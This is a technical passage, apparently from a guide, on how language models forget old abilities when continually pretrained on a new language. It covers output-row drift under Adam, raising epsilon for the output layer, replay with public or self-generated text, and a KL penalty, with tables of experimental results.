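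Extending the vocabulary makes most sense when the new language takes several times as many tokens as English, or when there are many new languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), for example, doubled Llama 3's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens to cover about 1,500 languages. For a single language at two or three tokens per word, keeping the existing vocabulary is simpler and makes it easier to merge models and compare losses.

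### Why the rows of absent tokens move

Training changes the vocabulary's weights even when the vocabulary itself stays the same. When a model trains on Korean, tokens such as "river" or "because" almost never occur, but their output embeddings still change at every step. Han and colleagues argue that these changes cause much of the forgetting.

Let $h$ be the vector that the last layer produces at some position in the text, and $w_t$ the output embedding of token $t$. The token's score is $z_t = w_t \cdot h$, and its probability is

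$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_t$ gives $p_t$ from the second term, and a further $-1$ from the first if $t$ is the correct token. Since $z_t$ changes with $w_t$ at the rate $h$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

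where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Training moves weights against the gradient. For a token that never occurs in the new text, the indicator is always 0, so every position pushes $w_t$ along $-p_t h$. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, one such step changes the token's score in that context by $-\eta\, p_t \lVert h \rVert^2$, which is always negative.

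Common tokens get the same push whenever they are not the right answer. When they are, the gradient pulls their rows back towards $h$, and the two forces roughly cancel once the model predicts each token about as often as it occurs. An absent token is never the right answer, so its row is never pulled back. The vectors $h$ at different positions have enough in common for the pushes to add up. In three models trained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the movement in absent tokens' rows (measured by squared distance), compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens.

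These pushes are tiny, because the model already gives an English word almost no probability in the middle of a Korean sentence. With plain gradient descent they would hardly matter. Most developers, however, train with Adam or a close variant, which rescales each weight's step:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If a gradient stays at $10^{-3}$, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both $10^{-3}$ and the step is almost exactly $\eta$. If it stays at $10^{-6}$, the step is $0.99\,\eta$. A gradient that keeps changing sign produces a small step, because $\hat m$ averages out near zero while $\sqrt{\hat v}$ doesn't. Adam therefore gives the largest steps to weights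 whose gradients are consistent, however small, and the gradients of absent tokens are among the most consistent.

The input matrix doesn't have this problem. A token's input row changes only when the token occurs in the text, so in models with separate input and output matrices, 35% to 51% of the input weights never received a gradient, while every output weight did.

### Counting the tokens at risk

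A developer can estimate the exposure before training. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in old-domain text whose token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new training text. Suppose the old text has ten tokens, and a developer counts each one in a Korean corpus:

| Token | Times in old text | Times in Korean corpus | Below 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 4,100 | No |
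| is | 2 | 1,800 | No |
| (full stop) | 1 | 900,000 | No |
| river | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| flows | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| cold | 1 | 40 | Yes |

Four of the ten positions hold a rare token, so the deficiency is 40%. The measure counts positions because a word that appears often in the old text has more effect on the loss on that text. Counting distinct tokens would give 50%.

For Pythia models, the deficiency was 33.9% when the new text was mathematics, 55.9% for code and 63.2% for Korean. Forgetting followed the same order in the 410-million-parameter model, at 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 nats, and in two other models. This ranking covers only three kinds of text. The Korean runs also used a higher learning rate, which in one case roughly quadrupled forgetting for 0.6% more learning. Even a quarter of 0.657 is well above the figure for code, so the order would probably hold. The measure can't predict how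 much a particular model will forget. Across ten configurations with different models, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 that Han and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for success.

In the runs that added Korean, the tests of old abilities covered only English, code and mathematics. Korean counted as old text when the new text was mathematics or code, but no run added a new language and then tested an old one other than English, which is the case a developer of a multilingual model most needs to know about. If the new language is Swahili, old languages in other scripts, such as Japanese or Hindi, have a deficiency close to 100%, and the theory predicts that they will suffer most from this kind of drift, while Spanish would share at least some tokens with the new text. Computing the deficiency separately for each old language takes only a little public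 text in each.

### Freezing one part at a time

To find out where forgetting happens, Han and colleagues repeated the same Korean training run many times on each of six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing a different group of weights each time. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group were contributing to it. They divided each model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body, meaning all the layers in between, and sorted the weights in each part by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, roughly the typical size of a weight's gradient.

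These are the results for the weights with the smallest gradients, in the five models that trained stably:

| Frozen weights | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|
| Output embeddings | 31.3% to 51.0% |
| Input embeddings | −1.5% to 1.4% |
| Body | −1.3% to 2.7% |
| Body, same number of weights as in the output group | 0.4% to 12.3% |

The last row is an important control because most output weights have tiny gradients, while very few body weights do. Freezing the output group did not reduce learning. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which uses one matrix for both input and output, freezing randomly chosen rows reduced forgetting by only 12.1% and learning by 4.5%, so the choice of rows matters.

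Half or more of the forgetting remains, though, and much of it is in the body. Freezing body weights with larger gradients removed 57.0% of forgetting in TinyLlama 1.1B and 56.3% in Pythia 410M, but reduced learning by 13.5% and 40.7%, respectively. The output rows are where a developer can prevent some forgetting without reducing learning.

### Raising epsilon for the output layer

Tracking which tokens are rare is unnecessary, because a single optimizer setting has nearly the same effect as freezing their rows. For a weight with a steady gradient, Adam's step is the learning rate multiplied by

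$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat v}}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Han and colleagues raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output matrix only. In Pythia 1.4B, the median $\sqrt{\hat v}$ was $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for output weights, most of which belong to rare tokens, and $9.1 \times 10^{-6}$ for body weights. The factors are:

| Weight | With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
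| Rare output row | 0.82 | 0.00045 |
| Typical body weight | 0.999 | 0.083 |

A rare row that used to take 82% of a full step now takes less than 0.05%. The body keeps the default $\epsilon$, so its factor stays at 0.999. If the developer raised $\epsilon$ everywhere, the body would slow to about a twelfth of its normal speed, and the model would learn less Korean. In the output matrix, rows for common Korean tokens have much larger gradients and still move. Those with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ move at roughly 10% to 50% of their normal speed.

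After 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, the change had these effects on forgetting, in nats:

| Model | Default | Raised epsilon | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
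| Pythia 12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

None of the seven models learned less Korean on average. Unusually, the remedy needs no old data, extra memory or extra computing time. But it leaves a lot of damage in some models. For example, OLMo 2's perplexity on English and code still doubles.

Raising epsilon isn't fully reliable either. On Pythia 410M, its effect varied widely between random seeds. The runs where it reduced forgetting least also tended to learn the least, and one learned 32.9% less than normal. An eighth model, Pythia 160M, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, and raising epsilon made its forgetting worse. At a tenth of that learning rate, raising epsilon removed 73.2% of the forgetting.

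Some of the forgetting also came from the learning rate, which Han and colleagues chose to maximize how much each model learned. Lowering it from $10^{-4}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ cut Qwen's forgetting from 0.63 to 0.14 nats but also reduced its learning by 15%. Then raising epsilon as well removed 69.5% of the remaining forgetting.

The effect didn't fade with longer training. In Pythia 6.9B, the reduction in forgetting rose from 53.9% to 62.3% over a run of 160 million tokens. Raising epsilon also combines well with replay. In Qwen at the lower rate, replacing 1% of the text with old examples removed 27.7% of forgetting, and adding the higher epsilon brought that to 79.8%. The benefit also seems to extend beyond loss. In a test with mathematics as the new text, a smaller rise in epsilon and 1% replay, Pythia 6.9B's average on five English benchmarks fell by 3.2 points with the default epsilon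 and by 0.5 with the raised one.

Other methods that need no old data did worse on Qwen. All the figures below are relative to the same run at the lower rate:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Raised epsilon for the output matrix | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Penalty on departing from the original predictions | 96.5% | −95.3% |
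| Very low learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| Freezing the six lowest layers | −2.5% | −11.4% |
| LoRA | 12.0% | −27.1% |

The penalty on predictions did badly partly because Han and colleagues applied it to the Korean text, where the developer wants the predictions to change.

The remedy, raising epsilon, depends on the new text lacking old tokens. In three models trained on English instructions, it removed only 5.6% to 14.6% of forgetting. On a Korean instruction dataset in the same format, it removed 29.8% to 43.3%. A new language that shares most of its tokens with the old ones would probably benefit less. The evidence for models above 1.4 billion parameters comes only from the Pythia family. The explanation applies only to optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately, as Adam does but Muon, a newer optimizer, does not.

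### Repairs after training

Han and colleagues tried several ways of reversing the rare rows' common drift after training, but they barely worked. Subtracting part of the drift reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it erased between 7.7% and 133.6% of what the model had learned of Korean, where anything over 100% means the model ended up worse at Korean than before training. In runs with 1% replay, fully restoring the rare rows to their original values made forgetting worse, by 12.3% early in training and by 68.7% at the end.

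Their explanation is that each row also picks up smaller changes of its own during training, which compensate for the common drift. When they removed those changes and kept the drift, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. This fits the failed repairs, but it also means that the downward push on English scores doesn't fully account for the damage. The freezing experiments show that stopping the rows from moving prevents forgetting, but not exactly how the movement causes it.

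The only edit that helped was moving every weight in the model part of the way back to its original value. In Qwen, again with 1% replay, this reversed between 11.4% and 81.0% of the forgetting and lost between 1.0% and 29.9% of the learning, depending on how far the weights were moved.

### When the output matrix has to train

LoRA normally leaves the output matrix fixed, which protects the rare rows. When Han and colleagues trained the matrix alongside the low-rank corrections in Qwen, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820 nats, and the model learned less Korean. Raising epsilon for the output matrix reduced forgetting to 0.252 nats and gave the best learning of the three runs. In TinyLlama, forgetting rose 16-fold, and raising epsilon removed 92.4% of the forgetting.

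LoRA runs use a learning rate about ten times higher than full training, which makes changes to the output matrix especially harmful. LoRA's low rank also provides some of the protection against forgetting. Training all of TinyLlama at that high rate with only the output matrix frozen caused 5.13 nats of forgetting.

A developer who extends the vocabulary with LoRA is likely to run into this, because the new tokens' rows need training and developers often do this by making the whole matrix trainable. Smith and colleagues found a similar problem during the first stage of their extension, when the body of the model was frozen. Training all the rows instead of only the new ones cut the score on a programming test from 43.9 to 1.8 and the share of outputs free of repetitive loops from 92% to 19%. They suspect that the old rows no longer matched the frozen body, but they didn't test this.

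Han and colleagues didn't extend a vocabulary, so nobody has shown that raising epsilon would be enough in that case. Freezing the old output rows and training only the new ones is the safer choice at first. The developer also needs to test the model's writing at this stage, because the model that looped and the one that didn't both scored 61.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

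## Using public text in place of the original data

Raising epsilon prevents only part of the forgetting, so most developers will also want to use replay. If the original data is unavailable, they can replay public text instead. They then have to decide how much to use, which text to choose, and when in the run to train on it.

### How much old text to mix in

If a share $r$ of the training text is replay, training minimises

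$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{new}} + r\,L_{\text{old}}$$

When replay makes up a fraction $r$ of the training data, a weight change that raises the old loss by one nat lowers the combined training loss only if it also lowers the new loss by more than $r/(1-r)$ nats. This threshold is 0.01 nats with 1% replay and 0.25 with 20%. Without replay, any reduction in the new loss is enough. Even a tiny share of replay therefore changes where training ends up. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) explains the effect of replay in the same way.

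Ibrahim and co-authors measured the trade-off in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of English, then on 200 billion tokens of German, replacing part of the German with original English text:

| Replay share | English loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before German training | 2.17 | – |
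| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Replaying 1% removed about half of the forgetting and raised the German loss by only 0.01. Replaying 25% removed 88%. When the new text was a different English collection instead of German, forgetting was 0.27 nats without replay and 0.09 with 1%. A new language therefore needs more replay than a milder change of text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of the original data prevents forgetting when a model trains on a limited amount of text from a target domain. That amount may not be enough when adding a language.

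Replay also takes computing power. If the developer adds replay without cutting any new-language text, a 25% share makes the training run a third longer and a 50% share doubles it. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a larger model would be a better use of that compute. Its models, with up to 6 billion parameters, learned English, French, German, Arabic and Japanese in turn, from 100 billion tokens per language. Replaying 25% was a better use of compute than a larger model, but a larger model was a better use than raising replay from 25% to 50%.

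All of these experiments replayed original data, so their percentages are only a starting point for substitute text.

### Choosing the public text

Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, added Estonian to Llama 3.1 8B. Meta hasn't released the model's training data, but it has said that code and multilingual text made up larger shares than in earlier Llama models. Dorkin and colleagues used this description to put together a mixture of public text:

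| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Estonian | 8.6 billion |
| English, mostly synthetic textbook-style material | 6.9 billion |
| Python code | 3.3 billion |
| Mathematics | 9.5 billion |
| Web documents with added instructions | 7.4 billion |

They began with a short warm-up phase on a similar but more carefully selected mixture, which also included Estonian text paired with English translations. For comparison, they trained another model on Estonian alone:

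| Test | Original model | Estonian only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian benchmarks | 54.0 | 64.1 | 69.5 |
| English benchmarks | 76.9 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| Translation into Estonian (BLEU) | 13.5 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 33.7 | 18.1 | 36.8 |

The mixture preserved most of the model's English and gave better Estonian benchmark scores than training on Estonian alone, although the Estonian-only model translated better into Estonian. But the mixture had about four times as many tokens, and its mathematics and instructions may have taught the model new skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay. Estonian speakers who compared chat versions of the two models showed no significant overall preference. The mixture contained no text meant to protect the other languages Llama 3.1 supports, such as Spanish, and Dorkin and colleagues tested only Estonian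 and English.

Public text can help even when the new text is narrow. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) found that training a model on Swedish news alone lowered its scores on newsroom tasks, while adding public code, English and general Swedish text raised them.

If the model's developer hasn't described the original mixture, its proportions can be estimated from text the model generates. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) does this by sampling text from the model and sorting it by subject with an automatic classifier. Matching the original proportions closely matters because badly chosen substitute text can make forgetting worse.

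### Similar perplexity, different abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tested how English replay affects learning the new language. They trained Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens, once with Basque alone and once with 20% English. The English text came from the Pile, a public collection, used in place of Llama 2's original training data.

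Training on Basque alone lowered perplexity on held-out Basque from 23.64 to 3.58, and training on Basque and English lowered it to 3.35, so both models predicted Basque about equally well. On multiple-choice tests written in Basque, however, the Basque-only model scored 28.89%, barely above the original model's 27.43%, while the model trained with English scored 34.14%. On a Basque maths test that required written-out answers, the Basque-only model scored 1.86% and the model trained with English scored 9.60%.

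To do well on the multiple-choice tests, a model has to know the material and also work out from the examples in the prompt what kind of answer to give. Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain (contextual pattern inference) to measure the second ability without using any language. Each prompt shows a few solved examples and one unsolved case, with no instructions:

- 12, 40, 7: 40
- 66, 31, 58: 66
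- 5, 9, 83: 83
- 27, 90, 14:

The answer is 90, because the pattern is to pick the largest number. Other tasks are to pick the smallest or middle number, the only odd or even one, or the first or last letter in alphabetical order. Each of the seven tasks has 150 prompts.

The original model scored 44.67% on Copain. The model trained with English scored nearly as well, at 43.43%, but the Basque-only model fell to 20.12%. Picking one of the listed items at random would score about 31%, so the Basque-only model must often have given answers that were not on the list.

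### Damage in the first steps

Without English, the Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then partly recovered. The effect on the Basque tests appeared much later. The model trained with English improved by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but the Basque-only model never showed that improvement.

Elhady and colleagues looked for earlier signs of the problem by measuring the perplexity of the right and wrong answers to the Basque questions. When the training mixture included English, the wrong answers soon became less probable, while the right ones stayed about as probable. With Basque alone, both became much less probable in the first few steps, and the gap between them stayed small.

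The weights also moved further from their original values without English. At step 100 they had moved 7 times as far as in the run with English, and at step 1,000 they had moved 15 times as far. Elhady and colleagues report that the Basque-only model moved further in its first 10 steps than the model trained with English did in its whole run. This is hard to explain, because the learning rate was still rising from near zero during those steps.

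They conclude that the sudden switch to Basque moves the weights too far and destroys the ability to learn from examples, which later keeps the model from doing well on Basque tasks. But one of their results shows that a model can predict Basque well and still learn from examples without doing well on Basque tasks. A LoRA run on Basque alone moved the weights very little, kept a Copain score of 39.61% and reached a perplexity of 3.68, but scored only 28.03% on the Basque tests. They suggest that LoRA constrained the model's learning too much, although its perplexity was close to that of full training.

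The benefit of English also varied between languages and models:

| Model and new language | Tests in the new language: original / without English / with English | Copain: original / without English / with English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 27.4 / 28.9 / 34.1 | 44.7 / 20.1 / 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 29.5 / 35.2 / 42.5 | 49.2 / 29.4 / 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 42.3 / 54.8 / 55.8 | 41.3 / 41.2 / 42.0 |
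| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 42.2 / 46.0 / 49.4 | 51.9 / 43.6 / 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5 / 32.7 / 34.3 | 44.7 / 23.8 / 32.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7 / 26.9 / 30.8 | 44.7 / 27.3 / 30.8 |

Including English in the training mixture helped Llama 3.1 only slightly. Elhady and colleagues think this is because the model already had some ability in Basque, which made the new text less of a change. But Gemma 2 started with almost the same Basque score and benefited more from the English, so there must be other reasons too. In Arabic and Indonesian, Llama 2's Copain score fell to about chance even with English in the mixture.

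### English only at the start, or averaged weights

If most of the damage happens early, the model may need English text only at the start of training. Elhady and colleagues tested this by including English in the first 1,000 steps and leaving it out of the other 9,000. Llama 2 7B scored 35.12% on the Basque tests, slightly above its score with English throughout. The 13-billion-parameter model and the Arabic run also did about as well as they had with English throughout, while the Indonesian score fell from 30.79% to 29.09%. If English made up 20% of the text in the first 1,000 steps, the whole run used only about 200 million tokens of it.

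However, they never tested the models' English. Their results show that English data early in training helps a model use its new language, but not that the model can still use English after 9,000 steps without it.

Their other remedy uses no English at all. Every $\eta$ steps, it replaces the weights with a moving average:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-\eta} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta'_t$$

Here $\theta'_t$ is the weights that ordinary training has just reached, $\theta_{t-\eta}$ is the weights from $\eta$ steps earlier, and $\alpha$ is 0.92, so the model keeps only 8% of each change in the weights. With $\eta = 1$ and training on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B reached a perplexity of 2.98 and scored 34.89% on the Basque tests and 42.66% on Copain, about the same as when English was included. Its maths score was lower, at 5.60% against 9.60%.

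The best interval depends on the language. Elhady and colleagues used an interval of $\eta = 10$ for Arabic and found that a poor choice either fails to prevent forgetting or limits learning.

The formula also has a problem. With $\eta = 1$, it is equivalent to ordinary training at 8% of the learning rate, or $8 \times 10^{-6}$. But when Elhady and colleagues lowered the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ in an early experiment, perplexity was 8.29 and the model scored only 27.42% on the Basque tests. Either the code didn't follow the formula, or the runs differed in some other way. A developer should test the method on a small scale before relying on it.

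### Choosing replay by measured forgetting

A fixed replay share spends as much on text the model remembers well as on text it is forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and colleagues instead choose each training batch by comparing how much the model could still learn from new text with how much it has forgotten of old text. A passage $x$ gets the score

$$\rho(x) = L_{\text{now}}(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

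where $L_{\text{now}}$ is the current model's loss on the passage and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model's loss. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures forgetting. For new text, it is a specialist that has already trained on the new language alone until it stopped improving, so the score estimates how much is left to learn.

At each step, the method scores twice as many passages as it needs, half of them new and half old, and trains on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a batch holds three passages and the candidates are:

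| Candidate | Loss now | Reference loss | Score | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German news | 2.10 | 1.70 | 0.40 | Yes |
| German law | 1.95 | 1.80 | 0.15 | Yes |
| German encyclopedia | 1.75 | 1.72 | 0.03 | No |
| French web page | 1.60 | 1.35 | 0.25 | Yes |
| English mathematics | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | No |
| Python code | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 | No |

The batch contains two German passages and one French passage, so a third of it is replay. The German encyclopedia passage has a higher loss than the French page, but the specialist does hardly any better on it, so there is little left to learn from it.

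At the start of training, the current model is the original model, so all old text scores zero and the batches are almost entirely German. As the model learns German and forgets other things, the share of replayed text rises, reaching 19% to 32% near the end of the runs. This is the opposite of Elhady and colleagues' schedule, which included English only at the start. The two results may be compatible, since Elhady and colleagues measured performance in the new language and learning from examples, while Thede and colleagues measured the loss of older knowledge in models that already knew German fairly well. Replaying old text throughout the run would guard against both problems.

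Thede and colleagues compared their method with fixed replay on two models. Nvidia's Nemotron 12B replayed its own original data, and Qwen 3.5 9B replayed the same Nvidia data as a substitute:

| Model and replay share | German loss | Forgetting (nats) | Drop in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, none | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron, fixed 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron, fixed 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
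| Nemotron, fixed 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron, on demand (24% on average) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, none | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen, fixed 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, fixed 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, fixed 65% | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, on demand (16% on average) | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

With the original data, replay on demand retained about as much as fixed 32% replay, and the model learned German slightly better. With public text instead, replay on demand removed 93% of the forgetting measured by loss but only 44% of the drop in task accuracy. Fixed 17% replay protected Qwen's task scores better, though each figure comes from a single run.

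### Why loss on substitute text can mislead

Thede and colleagues explain the mismatch with an approximation. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the average loss on the replay text changes by roughly

$$g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that loss at the original weights and $H$ describes how the loss curves around them. For original data, $g$ is close to zero, because pretraining has already lowered the loss on this text about as far as it can. Moving away from the original weights then tends to raise the loss. For substitute text, $g$ is not zero, so the model can lower its loss by learning the substitute, without recovering what it has forgotten.

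Suppose Qwen's loss on an Nvidia maths passage was 1.50 before training. Forgetting adds 0.10, but adapting to the style of Nvidia's text subtracts 0.10, so the loss is still 1.50 after training. The passage scores zero, and the method doesn't select it even though the model has become worse at maths.

The task results fit this explanation. Replay on demand protected Qwen's factual knowledge about as well as fixed replay did, but reasoning and maths still fell by about 6 points, which was less than the 10-point drop without replay but more than the drop with fixed replay. Fixed replay doesn't use the loss to select text, so a misleading loss can't affect which text it replays. It reduced the drop in task scores by at least as large a share for Qwen as for Nemotron, which suggests that the substitute text was good training material but a poor measure of what the model had forgotten.

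A possible fix is to score old text by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's. The divergence is lowest when the two models agree, whatever text the developer uses. Thede and colleagues didn't test this fix because it would require storing or recomputing the original model's full predictions for every token.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate training run for the specialist and the current model has to score two passages for every one it trains on. A smaller model can do the scoring instead. When Qwen 3.5 4B chose the batches for a 35-billion-parameter model, the larger model lost 5.0 points of task accuracy, slightly more than the 4.4 points lost with fixed 32% replay. A developer who has only public text is probably better off replaying a fixed share of it.

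### What a little original data buys

A small sample of the original data can repair a lot of damage, as an experiment with a speech model shows. Concina, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *MEUSLI*, connected a speech encoder to a language model so that it could transcribe 28 European languages. They then trained it on 30 hours of Ukrainian, with and without replaying 1,000 original samples per language. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken:

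| Language | Before | Ukrainian only | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.09% | 90.34% | 4.82% |
| French | 7.83% | 68.90% | 7.96% |
| German | 7.79% | 15.50% | 9.54% |
| English | 6.34% | 9.02% | 5.20% |
| Polish | 8.68% | 100.6% | 10.95% |
| Czech | 11.32% | 108.0% | 15.21% |
| Ukrainian | 107% | 16.34% | 17.56% |

Replay repaired most of the damage but made Ukrainian results 1.2 points worse. Part of the collapse came from the model writing Ukrainian when given speech in other languages, which may be easier to reverse than a real loss of knowledge. The experiment also trained fewer than 20 million weights, and did so for speech transcription, so the result may not carry over to continued pretraining on text.

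A thousand samples per language is also a lot of replay data. If the replay covered all 28 languages and each recording lasted five seconds, it would total about 39 hours, more than the Ukrainian data.

### Covering dozens of old languages

If a developer trains on the 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili that Owodunni and Kumar collected, a 25% replay share adds 400 million tokens of old text. Split evenly, that provides 50 million tokens for each of Llama 3.1's eight supported languages, but less than 3 million for each of the more than 140 that Gemma 3 covers. Giving 140 languages 50 million tokens each would take 7 billion, nearly six times the amount of Swahili. None of these experiments shows how much substitute text each old language needs.

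The developer could save compute by using more replay text for the languages the model forgets most. In the Nemotron German run, replay on demand did something similar by sampling the most vulnerable kinds of text at up to 2.1 times their share of the replay data. A simpler version is to do a fairly long trial run without replay, measure the loss in each old language, and divide the replay text accordingly.

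How closely an old language is related to the new one doesn't reliably predict how much of it the model will forget. Spanish declined less when Llama 3.1 was trained on Galician than when it was trained on Swahili, but Polish and Czech declined the most when the speech model was trained on Ukrainian, which is related to both. Some of the languages that need protection may also have very little clean public text, which leaves the model itself as the main source of replacement data.

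## Training on text the model generates itself

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate its training text, so passages sampled from a released model resemble the data its developer kept private. Self-generated replay uses those passages in place of old data. It takes three steps:

1. Save a frozen copy of the released model.
2. Give the copy only the token that marks the start of a text. Draw the next token at random according to the copy's probabilities, append it, and repeat until the passage is long enough. Generate as many passages as needed.
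3. Train the model on new-language text. At each training step, also run a few of the sampled passages through both the model and the frozen copy, and penalise the model wherever their predictions differ.

### The penalty on changed predictions

The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the next-token loss on the new language and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each position in a sampled passage, the penalty is the KL divergence

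$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\theta(v)}$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability the frozen copy gives to token $v$ and $\theta(v)$ is the probability the current model gives it. The penalty is zero when the two agree. When Han and colleagues applied a similar penalty to the Korean text itself, it blocked nearly all learning. Here it applies only to the samples, so the model is free to change its predictions on the new language.

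Suppose a sampled passage has reached "The capital of France is", and training on Swahili has disturbed the model's predictions:

| Next token | Frozen copy | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| located | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The penalty at this position is 0.80 log(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.20), or about 0.20 nats.

A simpler option is to train on the samples with the ordinary next-token loss. For a whole passage $x$ drawn from the frozen copy,

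$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\pi(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term depends only on the frozen copy, so training can't change it. The second term is the average next-token loss on the samples. Both methods therefore move the weights in the same direction on average.

The next-token version is noisier because each sample contains only one of the tokens that could have come next. The gradient for a token's score is its current probability, minus 1 if that token comes next in the sample. For "Paris" that is −0.50 if the sample continues with "Paris" and +0.50 if it doesn't. "Paris" comes next with probability 0.80, so the average is −0.30, the same as the KL gradient (0.50 − 0.80). Once the model matches the copy again, the KL gradient is zero, but the next-token gradient is still −0.20 or +0.80, depending on the sample, and averages to zero only over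 many samples.

The KL penalty takes more computing resources because it uses the frozen copy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so storing these probabilities at two bytes each would take about 257 gigabytes per million tokens of replay. It is usually easier to keep the frozen copy in memory and recompute its predictions.

### From stored examples to a single start token

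Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, trained the smallest GPT-2 model on a series of tasks and, before each new task, had it write imitation examples of the earlier ones for replay. After three tasks, the average score was 39.3 without replay, 79.7 with imitation examples and 81.0 with real ones. But they had trained the model to write such examples from the first task on, and a released model may not have had this training.

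Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, instead showed Llama 2 7B two examples from earlier tasks and asked it to generate more like them. The most recently trained version of the model then rewrote the answers in the generated examples. After five tasks, the average score was 52.2, compared with 50.3 when they replayed 10% of the real data and 19.0 with no replay. The examples in the prompts came from 1% of the old data, so the method still needs some of that data unless someone writes the examples by hand.

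Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, sampled from the start token alone. They trained OLMo 1B on mathematics questions and compared its own samples with its original training data, both with next-token loss:

| Training | Average on old tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With original data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
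| With the model's own samples | 28.2 | 29.3 |

Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that the original text did worse because it is noisy and highly varied. However, most of its 3.5-point deficit on old tasks comes from one of the four groups of tests, BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 10.7 and the generated text scored 23.2. On commonsense questions the two kinds of replay were almost equal. The more useful result for a developer is that the old-task average was still 27.6 with only one generated sample for every ten mathematics examples.

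### Spanish after English

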